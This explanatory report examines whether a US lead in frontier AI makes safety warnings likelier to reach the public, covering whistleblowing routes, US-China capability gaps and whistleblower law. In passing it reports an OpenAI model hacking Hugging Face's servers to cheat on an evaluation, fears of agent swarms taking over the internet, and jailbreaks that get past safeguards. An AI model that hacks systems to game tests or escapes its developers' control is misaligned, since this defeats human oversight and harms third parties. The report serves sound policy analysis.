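# Whether a lead in frontier AI makes safety warnings more or less likely to reach the public, and the US–China case

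## How knowledge of danger leaves an AI lab

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A small number of companies train them. The strongest models come from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are some months behind. In this field, a lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near this level.

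One argument for keeping the United States ahead in AI is that employees of American labs can tell the public about dangers they see, while employees of Chinese labs cannot. The opposing argument is that racing to stay ahead also silences people, through contracts, dismissals, commercial pressure and state secrecy. In both arguments, knowledge of danger starts inside a lab, and it can reach the public in only a few ways.

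### What the staff see first

A lab usually finishes training a model weeks or months before the public can use it. In between, employees test what it can do, train it to refuse harmful requests, and often use it to work on the lab's own code. Some systems stay internal longer. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased. The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) conclude in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks.

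The danger may be an ability, such as hacking, or misbehaviour in a test. In July 2026 the public learned that an OpenAI model had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). The danger may also come from the company itself. Its security may be so weak that a foreign government could steal the model's weights (its trained parameters), or managers in a hurry may skip a safeguard. Insiders have the biggest advantage in knowing about these company failings, because outsiders who test a model cannot see a company's decision to cut testing short.

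### One finding, six routes

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical lab that trains a model that beats its competitors on a wide range of tests. A routine internal safety evaluation then finds that, after a bit of jailbreaking (wording requests to get past the safeguards), the model will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. The lab is under intense pressure to release the model. It adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could get around, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. The case helps trace how the real result could get out if one of the testers wanted it known.

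The company could still publish the finding. Disclosure means that the company itself publishes risk information, by choice or because the law requires it. It usually does this in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, safety tests and known faults that normally appears at release. The tester's manager, the lawyers and the executives may each soften or cut her numbers before they reach the card. In the invented case, the finding is dropped at this stage. It could also be dropped more quietly if the lab kept the model for internal use, since there would be no release to write a card for. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, the United States mostly did not require safety evaluations, audits or incident reports.

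She could go to a government agency. This would be whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger inside an organization to a regulator, the press or the public without the employer's approval. Fear of retaliation is likely to be the first obstacle, whether dismissal, demotion, lawsuits, loss of equity or other punishment for speaking. The lab in the story may not have broken any law, and Bullock and Arnold doubted that a tester who lost her job over such a report would have had any legal recourse. If she reports anyway, the agency has to understand what she sends, have the power to act on it, and then decide whether to tell anyone. It could act on a confidential report without the public ever learning of the danger. Where an agency does have the power to act, many insiders' reports can get through. Between 2012 and mid-2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates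 American financial markets, awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers.

A tester could also resign and say why, but contracts are the main obstacle. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to reveal the test result, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids current or former employees to criticise the company at all. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad agreements of both kinds or lose equity that had already vested. According to Bullock and Arnold, these would have ruled out even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A tester who resigns without giving reasons breaks neither kind of agreement, but the public learns only that she has left.

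An employee who leaks to a journalist avoids public exposure, usually by staying anonymous, but still breaches her contract. One security researcher spoke anonymously for Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* because his employer had not authorised him to speak publicly. Anonymity protects her less if only a dozen people saw the evaluation she leaks. The newspaper also has to confirm a result that the lab will deny, and may drop the story if it can't. Legal protection is uncertain too. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect reports to officials and within the company, but not to the media.

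An outside evaluator might find a problem independently. Labs sometimes invite testers in before release, and an embedded evaluator has continuing access, much like an employee's. The lab normally decides which version of the model outsiders see, for how long, and what they may publish, so it can, without lying, keep them from finding or reporting a problem. A tester who has a week with a polished version of the model could easily miss a jailbreak. An embedded evaluator is more likely to hear that the staff don't trust the safeguards.

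Outsiders can test a released model without cooperation from anyone inside the lab. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the hacking capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) soon after the model's release on 16 July. Shen (2026) covered the results in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* on 24 July, three days before Moonshot's target date for publishing the weights.

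Outside testers can examine open-weight models most thoroughly, because anyone can download, run and test the trained parameters. With a closed model, they have to work through the company's interface. Hajdari describes Chinese AI companies as consistently committed to openness, so outsiders can do the most testing on models from the labs whose employees, on the argument above, cannot speak. In the invented case, a competent outside team might well rediscover the hacking ability after release, but by then customers would have the model, and if the weights were public, nobody could recall them. The team would also need an insider or a document to learn what the company had known beforehand.

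### Belief and fact

A public warning is a statement to the public that an AI system or project is dangerous. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that AI might kill everyone gives a public warning, but this isn't whistleblowing because the employer approves. A tester who confidentially reports a failed test to an agency is whistleblowing without warning the public. A leak that a newspaper prints is both whistleblowing and a public warning. A company that admits the failed test in its system card is making a disclosure, which may also be a public warning if the wording is plain enough.

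Public warnings can state a belief ("this could kill us") or reveal a new fact ("this model failed this test"). In July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in came to light, and more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs then signed a petition urging the US government to help "pace" the industry, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. The petition showed what many insiders wanted and, by implication, what they feared, but the new fact, the break-in, was already public.

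Confidentiality agreements usually stop employees from sharing facts but not opinions, while non-disparagement agreements also restrict critical opinions. An employee bound only by a confidentiality agreement can therefore say that she is frightened but not why, and her listeners can't tell whether her fear rests on a test result or on arguments anybody could read online. Proposed whistleblower law also tends to protect facts more than opinions. The 2025 bill covers "substantial and specific" dangers, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would probably not protect someone who reports fears of highly speculative future harms. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, when many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

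Insiders can therefore voice their beliefs more easily, but other people find those beliefs harder to check or act on. The number of insiders who have spoken out is a poor measure of how much the public has learned.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

An American "lead" in AI can mean either that the US is ahead or how far ahead it is. A country has the lead if its labs have the most capable models, so people working at those labs are the most likely to encounter a new danger first. The margin is the distance to the next rival, usually given in months, and it determines how much time there is to hear a warning and respond before the rival has an equally capable model. A country could hold the lead for years with a margin of only weeks. A country's lead also differs from a company's, since Anthropic could be well ahead of every Chinese lab but level with OpenAI.

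The United States leads, at least among released models. Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on a widely used index.

That score comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which also has the newest estimate of the margin, 93 days on 3 December 2026. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on a common scale. He measured the margin from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The other 29 days are the time since then, because by this method the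 margin grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Fable 5.2 has meanwhile raised the top score to 368.

Measuring the lag from the leader's first model at or above the laggard's score understates it if that model jumped well past the score, while measuring from the leader's last model below the score overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores and compare the lines, but grants that the answer then depends on the choice of line and that a smooth line hides sudden breaks. A bigger worry is that the three-month figure leaves out China's closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max line, one of which could be nearer the frontier than Kimi.

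Most earlier estimates were longer. On the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American leaders took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months until Kimi K3 arrived in July. The gap has probably shrunk, but these estimates use different tests and models, so it is uncertain by how much.

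The lag also varies with the skill tested and with whether the test questions are public. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private, perhaps because developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to questions they can see. The hacking lag may be more relevant to warnings, because a tester who notices a dangerous hacking ability at an American lab could be seeing it half a year before any counterpart in China.

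Some sources measure the US lead as a percentage difference in model scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Hajdari cites, put the leading American model 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. A small difference in score can take months to close. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 8% below the leader and three months behind it.

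None of these methods covers unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". Raschka also acknowledges that labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models. Nobody outside the labs can measure the gap between each side's best unreleased models, which would show whose staff are likely to see a danger first.

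The margin may also depend on what American labs do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, and above all distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They ask how large the margin would be if American labs slowed down. If much of China's progress comes from American models, a slower American frontier would slow the Chinese labs as well, and a three-month pause would not necessarily use up a three-month margin.

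## The argument for an American lead, step by step

The argument that an American lead makes warnings likelier has five premises:

1. Signs of danger appear first at the leading lab.
2. That lab's employees see them.
3. American employees can speak about what they see, and some will.
4. Chinese employees in the same position could not.
5. The public and governments act on what they hear.

The first four premises are enough to conclude that an American lead makes warnings about frontier AI more likely to reach the public. The fifth is there because a warning doesn't protect anyone if everybody ignores it. Premise 4 is stronger than it needs to be, because the conclusion would still follow if Chinese employees had some chance of speaking, as long as American employees had a better one.

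### Who holds which premise

No one seems to have published the whole argument, so the list above combines claims that different people make separately, often in support of something else. Commenters in online debates come closest, arguing that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to hear about reckless projects. Others reply that top labs publish little wherever they are.

Anthropic comes close to premise 1 when it describes the Anthropic Institute, its in-house research group. In the institute's research agenda, Anthropic (2026) reports early evidence from inside the lab that software engineering jobs are changing, that its own systems create new threats, and that AI is beginning to speed up AI research. Elsewhere, Anthropic says the institute has "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and promises candid reports. This is only a promise, however,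 and the company decides what to share. The agenda's offer to be "an early warning signal" concerns economic disruption.

Premise 2 has the most supporters, including Bullock and Arnold. In a 2024 open letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff called employees "among the few people" who could hold the companies accountable to the public while government oversight was lacking. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, goes further, writing in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

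The obvious example for premise 3 is Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The 2024 letter is weaker evidence that Americans feel free to speak, because only seven of its 13 signatories gave their names (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

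Supporters of premise 4 mostly infer it from China's political system. In *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？*, an article on the Chinese portal Sina, Chen (陈, 2026) asks why China is so quiet while Americans argue fiercely about AI doom. That silence alone can't establish premise 4, because it could reflect fear, a lack of alarm, or the fact that staff at less advanced labs have had less to be alarmed about.

Benton appears to hold a version of premise 5, since he doubts that the political will to restrain AI will appear while outsiders cannot see the frontier. Public attention to AI risk did surge after Coxon's resignation, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, observed, although company chiefs who called for a slowdown added to it. Governments were less receptive. By the end of that month China's foreign ministry had dismissed the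 idea of slowing down as "fearmongering" and President Trump had denounced a "sick conspiracy", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

A person can accept some of these premises and still reject the conclusion. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio agrees with premise 2, telling lab employees that they have vastly more information than the public. But in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he rejects the claim that the United States must get to self-improving AI before China, because he thinks neither country is prepared to build it safely. People who want an American lead usually have reasons other than this argument.

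### Anthropic's case and Ding's reply

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, sets out those other reasons at length. It describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls on chip exports and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time of publication as "at least several months".

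It argues that the political system that produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone else. It also argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could free them from that limit. If China led, it claims, the Chinese military could field a new ability within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like it, the Communist Party would have had first access and could have used the model to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that a close race could discourage safety work, and that Chinese labs publish less about safety than American ones.

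The paper never mentions whistleblowing. Its Mythos example comes closest to the argument about warnings, because it concerns who learns of a dangerous ability first. In the actual case, Anthropic released the model to selected partners in April and told the public what it could do, so no employee had to warn the public without the company's approval. The episode supports premise 1 and shows an American company disclosing a danger, but it isn't evidence of what the staff would have done if the company had kept quiet.

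Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs it wants to hold back, which is one reason to read its critics. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which questions seven of the company's assumptions. Most of his objections concern speed and power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Ding mocks the slip to 2028. He argues that armies took decades to adopt electricity and will not adopt AI in weeks. He doubts that China would win on adoption, because its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also thinks Anthropic presents a false choice between two separate national industries, since the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. He considers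 Anthropic poorly placed to object to distillation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

The parts of Ding's piece most relevant to warnings are two footnotes. In one, he concedes "some validity" to the claim about first access, because China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige a lab to share a Mythos-like ability with the government first. But a study he cites found that the rules are unclear about who has to report and how serious a flaw must be, and that Chinese researchers were still contributing to vulnerability disclosures. In the other, he says he isn't convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes, and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

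Ding's joke about timing looks wrong now. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. A reader had complained under Ding's post that Ding barely considered this possibility. His point about slow adoption still holds, because an army can take years to reorganise however good the models get. But it matters less for the dangers that lab employees are likely to report, such as a model breaking out of a test and attacking another company, which can happen without any army adopting the model.

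Ding closes by saying that he had expected more debate about the paper, and notes that many of the people best qualified to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to. If he is right, commercial pressure can discourage criticism even from people who have never signed a contract with the company.

### The chance that somebody speaks

Premises 2 to 4 depend on how many people know about a danger and how likely each of them is to speak. A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

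Suppose that n insiders know of a danger and that each speaks publicly with probability q, independently of the others. Each stays silent with probability 1 − q, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 200 insiders and a 1% chance for each, the probability that all stay silent is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that the public hears from at least one of them is about 87%.

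| Invented case | Insiders who know (n) | Chance that each speaks (q) | Chance that at least one speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many know, little fear | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| Many know, much fear | 200 | 0.05% | 10% |
| Few know, little fear | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Few know, leaks easy to trace | 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

The second row represents a Chinese lab under the argument's assumptions. Fear makes each person there one-twentieth as likely to speak, which lowers the chance of a warning to about 10%. About 4,000 people would have to know the secret for that chance to return to 87%.

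The third row gives almost the same result as the second, even though nobody has been frightened. The result depends mostly on n times q, the expected number of people who speak, which is 2 in the first row and 0.1 in the second and third. An American lab that tells 10 people about a test result instead of 200 reduces this number as much as it would by frightening all 200. It may have respectable reasons for limiting access, such as keeping spies away from its research. Secrecy probably lowers q as well, as in the last row, because anonymity protects a leaker less in a small group.

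Automation could shrink n further. Anthropic says that a growing share of scientific research runs with less and less active human oversight. Its point about rulers who no longer need human enforcers also raises a problem for labs, since a lab that needs fewer researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers.

Colleagues don't decide independently whether to speak up, and assuming that they do usually makes a warning look more likely than it is. They share an employer, a contract and often a financial stake in the company, so whatever silences one of them tends to silence the rest. They also share a mood. In a statement that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people had accepted the race and got on with their work.

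Suppose the first lab is equally likely to have an open or a closed climate. In an open climate, each of the 200 insiders has a 2% chance of speaking, and in a closed one, nobody speaks. The average is still 1% each, but the chance of at least one warning falls from 87% to 49%. The open climate can't make up for the closed one, because it raises the chance of a warning only from 87% to 98%, while the closed climate lowers it to zero. More generally, the chance that all n insiders stay silent, (1 − q)ⁿ, is a convex function of q, so any shared variation in q around the same average raises the chance of total silence.

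The same coin toss lowers the fearful lab's chance only slightly, from about 10% to 9%. When the climate varies in this way, the gap between the two labs shrinks from 77 percentage points to about 40, so treating insiders as independent also exaggerates that gap.

Some people also speak out because a colleague did. Benton had planned to explain his departure eventually, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Such followers draw more attention to a warning and perhaps make it more credible, but they don't make the first one more likely. Counting everyone who has spoken therefore overestimates q. If 1% of staff speak but half of them only follow a colleague, the chance that each person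 speaks unprompted is 0.5%, and the chance that 200 insiders produce a warning is 63%.

The formula can also underestimate the chance of a warning, as when worried colleagues agree that one of them will speak for all. But such pacts seem much less common than shared contracts and shared fatalism.

### Does danger show first at the leader?

Premise 1 is most convincing for dangers that come from a model's ability alone. A model that can't break into a well-defended network won't do so by accident, however careless its developer. *Virtual Fireside*, a discussion of Chinese AI, notes that the strongest Chinese open model failed outright in the most severe category of government tests of hacking ability, so only staff at the leading labs have had any ability of that kind to observe.

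Danger also depends on how careful a lab is, and the claim that Chinese labs are careless weakens the case for an American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises Amodei's prediction that projects tied to the Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Amodei is warning about a Chinese lead. But if Chinese labs are that careless, one of them could lose control of a model weaker than the best American one before any American lab has a comparable accident. The witnesses would be Chinese employees, who by premise 4 can't speak, and an American lead wouldn't change that.

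The record so far doesn't show which matters more. The worst publicly known incident is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Benton says Anthropic has avoided anything as bad partly through luck. So among labs of roughly equal ability, chance and carefulness may determine which one sees a danger first. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, which fits premise 1, but the public record would look the same if Chinese labs had had accidents and kept them quiet.

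Some dangers never involve a leading lab. *Virtual Fireside* also describes how a team reversed the scoring function of an ordinary drug-discovery model to make it look for harmful molecules. Running on a desktop computer, the model produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. It had well under 100 million parameters, far too few to count as frontier AI. A country can also lead in one field and trail in another. Bauschard suggests that China might have the stronger robotics industry and America the better military software, in which case Chinese engineers would probably be the first to see what goes wrong with capable robots.

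The most damaging objection is that followers catch up. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese companies were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. If a Chinese lab had the same lead, American employees would encounter the same danger about six months after their Chinese counterparts.

If the fearful Chinese lab reaches a dangerous ability first, there is a 10% chance that somebody there speaks. Some months later the American lab gets there too, and 200 of its employees see the same thing, which raises the chance that at least one person in either lab has spoken to 88%. If the American lab goes first, the chance is 87% straight away and 88% once the Chinese lab has caught up. The final figure is the same in either order, as the first two rows of the table show. For a danger that every lab meets at the same level of ability, an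 American lead therefore mainly makes the warning earlier, by about the length of the lead.

If the leading Chinese lab published its model's weights, the delay could be even shorter, because American researchers could test the model without building their own first. This may be becoming less likely, as Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. The delay would be longest if China had a wide lead, and if the lead were so wide that American labs never caught up, the original argument would apply again.

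An earlier warning is valuable if the danger is moving fast. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. On that timetable, a three-month delay in the warning would use up a quarter to half of the time left to prepare. If Ding is right that AI may need a decade or more to change the balance of power, the same delay would matter very little for dangers of that slower kind.

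## What the law lets American lab employees say

The argument for an American lead assumes that American lab employees can speak about the dangers they see. That depends partly on American law, which gives them some protection when they report a danger to officials but almost none when they tell the public.

### Danger without illegality

An American company can usually dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but most of them, including California's general whistleblower law, cover only reports that the employer has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold considered the California law the most important existing protection for lab employees in mid-2025. It protects an engineer who reports that her company is cheating on its taxes, but perhaps not the tester in their hypothetical case.

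Congress has closed this gap in other industries. Federal law protects railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions", for example. Aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety also have their own whistleblower laws, but AI has none at the federal level, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). The Harvard law student Ben Gantt suggests that a dismissed employee could instead sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, which forty-four states allow in some form. But Wilson and colleagues write that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer violated, which she can't do here.

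Securities law offers a partial way around the problem. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede such reports, including through confidentiality agreements. To use these rules, an employee has to present an AI danger as a fraud on investors, for example by reporting that the company promised them careful testing and then skipped it. Wilson and colleagues note that this reasoning fails if the company made no safety promises.

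The main laws and proposals compare as follows.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rules | People with evidence of securities violations | Securities violations | The SEC | Not protected |
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of any law | Government agencies, managers | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Not protected |
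| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, public bodies | Not protected |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | – | – | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees, former employees, contractors | Federal violations, neglected dangers, security holes | Officials, Congress, managers | Not protected |
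| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with work ties | Breaches of certain EU laws | The employer, public authorities | Protected in some cases |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets some employees report a danger even if it breaks no law. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish her for reporting the danger to the people the law specifies, or use a contract to stop her.

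The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research institute LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. LawAI also worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause.

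Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are protected when they report these dangers. LawAI thinks this could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. Contractors get no protection, although labs often hire them to test models. The law also applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known examples, OpenAI and xAI, though the number has probably grown since.

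SB 53 may help employees more by creating new violations for them to report. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it may not make materially false statements about those risks. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report a breach to the government. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the lab lied about its test results. If the lab's revenue were above the threshold and the lie concerned a catastrophic risk, the law would now protect its California employees if they reported it to the government.

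An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also intervene before the case is over, and has to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so a large lab would have more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

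Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports, and inform officers and directors every quarter. But no rule explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify that person. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. She could therefore use it properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished her.

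### New York's old law and its new one

New York's RAISE Act regulates the same kind of developers from 1 January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. The version amended in March 2026 does not include these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates their removal to an earlier amendment, but in both accounts the final law has no whistleblower protections of its own.

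Employees in New York are still better off than this suggests. The state's general whistleblower law, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It doesn't require a violation, a minimum number of deaths or a job in safety, and it includes former employees and independent contractors. Its list of public bodies includes members of Congress, who may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, which doesn't define the phrase. In most of these respects, a tester in a lab's New York office has more protection than one in San Francisco.

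She normally has to tell a supervisor first and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. She can skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act. If the company retaliates, she has two years to sue, and a court can order it to take her back or pay punitive damages. But this law doesn't protect her if she goes straight to a newspaper.

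### What Congress might add or remove

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend whistleblower protection nationwide, but it was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress to expand the proposals before passing any of them, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

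The bill would let current and former employees and contractors report violations of federal law, security holes that could let someone steal a model, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, along with double back pay and damages, and no contract could waive these rights.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but think the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a mistake. A whistleblower would have to prove that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They also note that the bill does not cover violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would get no federal protection. The bill also would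 not stop a company from withdrawing its sponsorship of a foreign employee's visa, and people on such visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

Washington could also override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that raised the possibility of suing states over "the most onerous and excessive" ones (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The law firm DLA Piper thought the bill could override three states' laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI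 Act*, 2026).

The two representatives introduced a reworked bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its sponsors say on Capitol Releases that it interferes less with state law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed it as pending in committee in September. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal efforts to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress cancelled SB 53's disclosure duties without replacing them, most of the AI-specific violations that Californian employees can now report would no longer be violations, even if the whistleblower section survived.

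### The European exception

European Union law protects some warnings to the public. Under the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, a worker can go public after reporting a breach to the authorities if they fail to act in time, usually within three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or a cover-up. LawAI adds that the directive also covers family members, who lack this protection in California, where both spouses often work in the AI industry.

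The EU's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the directive's protection was due to cover such reports from August 2026. The European rules are therefore also built around reports of lawbreaking. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger is more likely to be breaking the law there. An employee in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but European law would probably not protect her if her American employer fired her for it.

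Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule on public disclosure to the American bill. An employee could go public if official channels had failed or were clearly futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Classified information would still be excluded.

### Contracts, equity and the 2024 dispute

Even where a whistleblower law applies, an employee may believe her contract forbids her to speak. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The employee also hadn't known of any government channel for whistleblowers.

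The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on governance and safety, refused to sign one when he left that April. He said the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, the agreement banned people from revealing that it existed. More than 500 people may have signed it.

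OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known that the company could take back equity, though Vox reported that he and other leaders had approved the terms. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from them, except those it had also promised not to disparage. Anthropic had used similar terms in severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that it had begun removing them on 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

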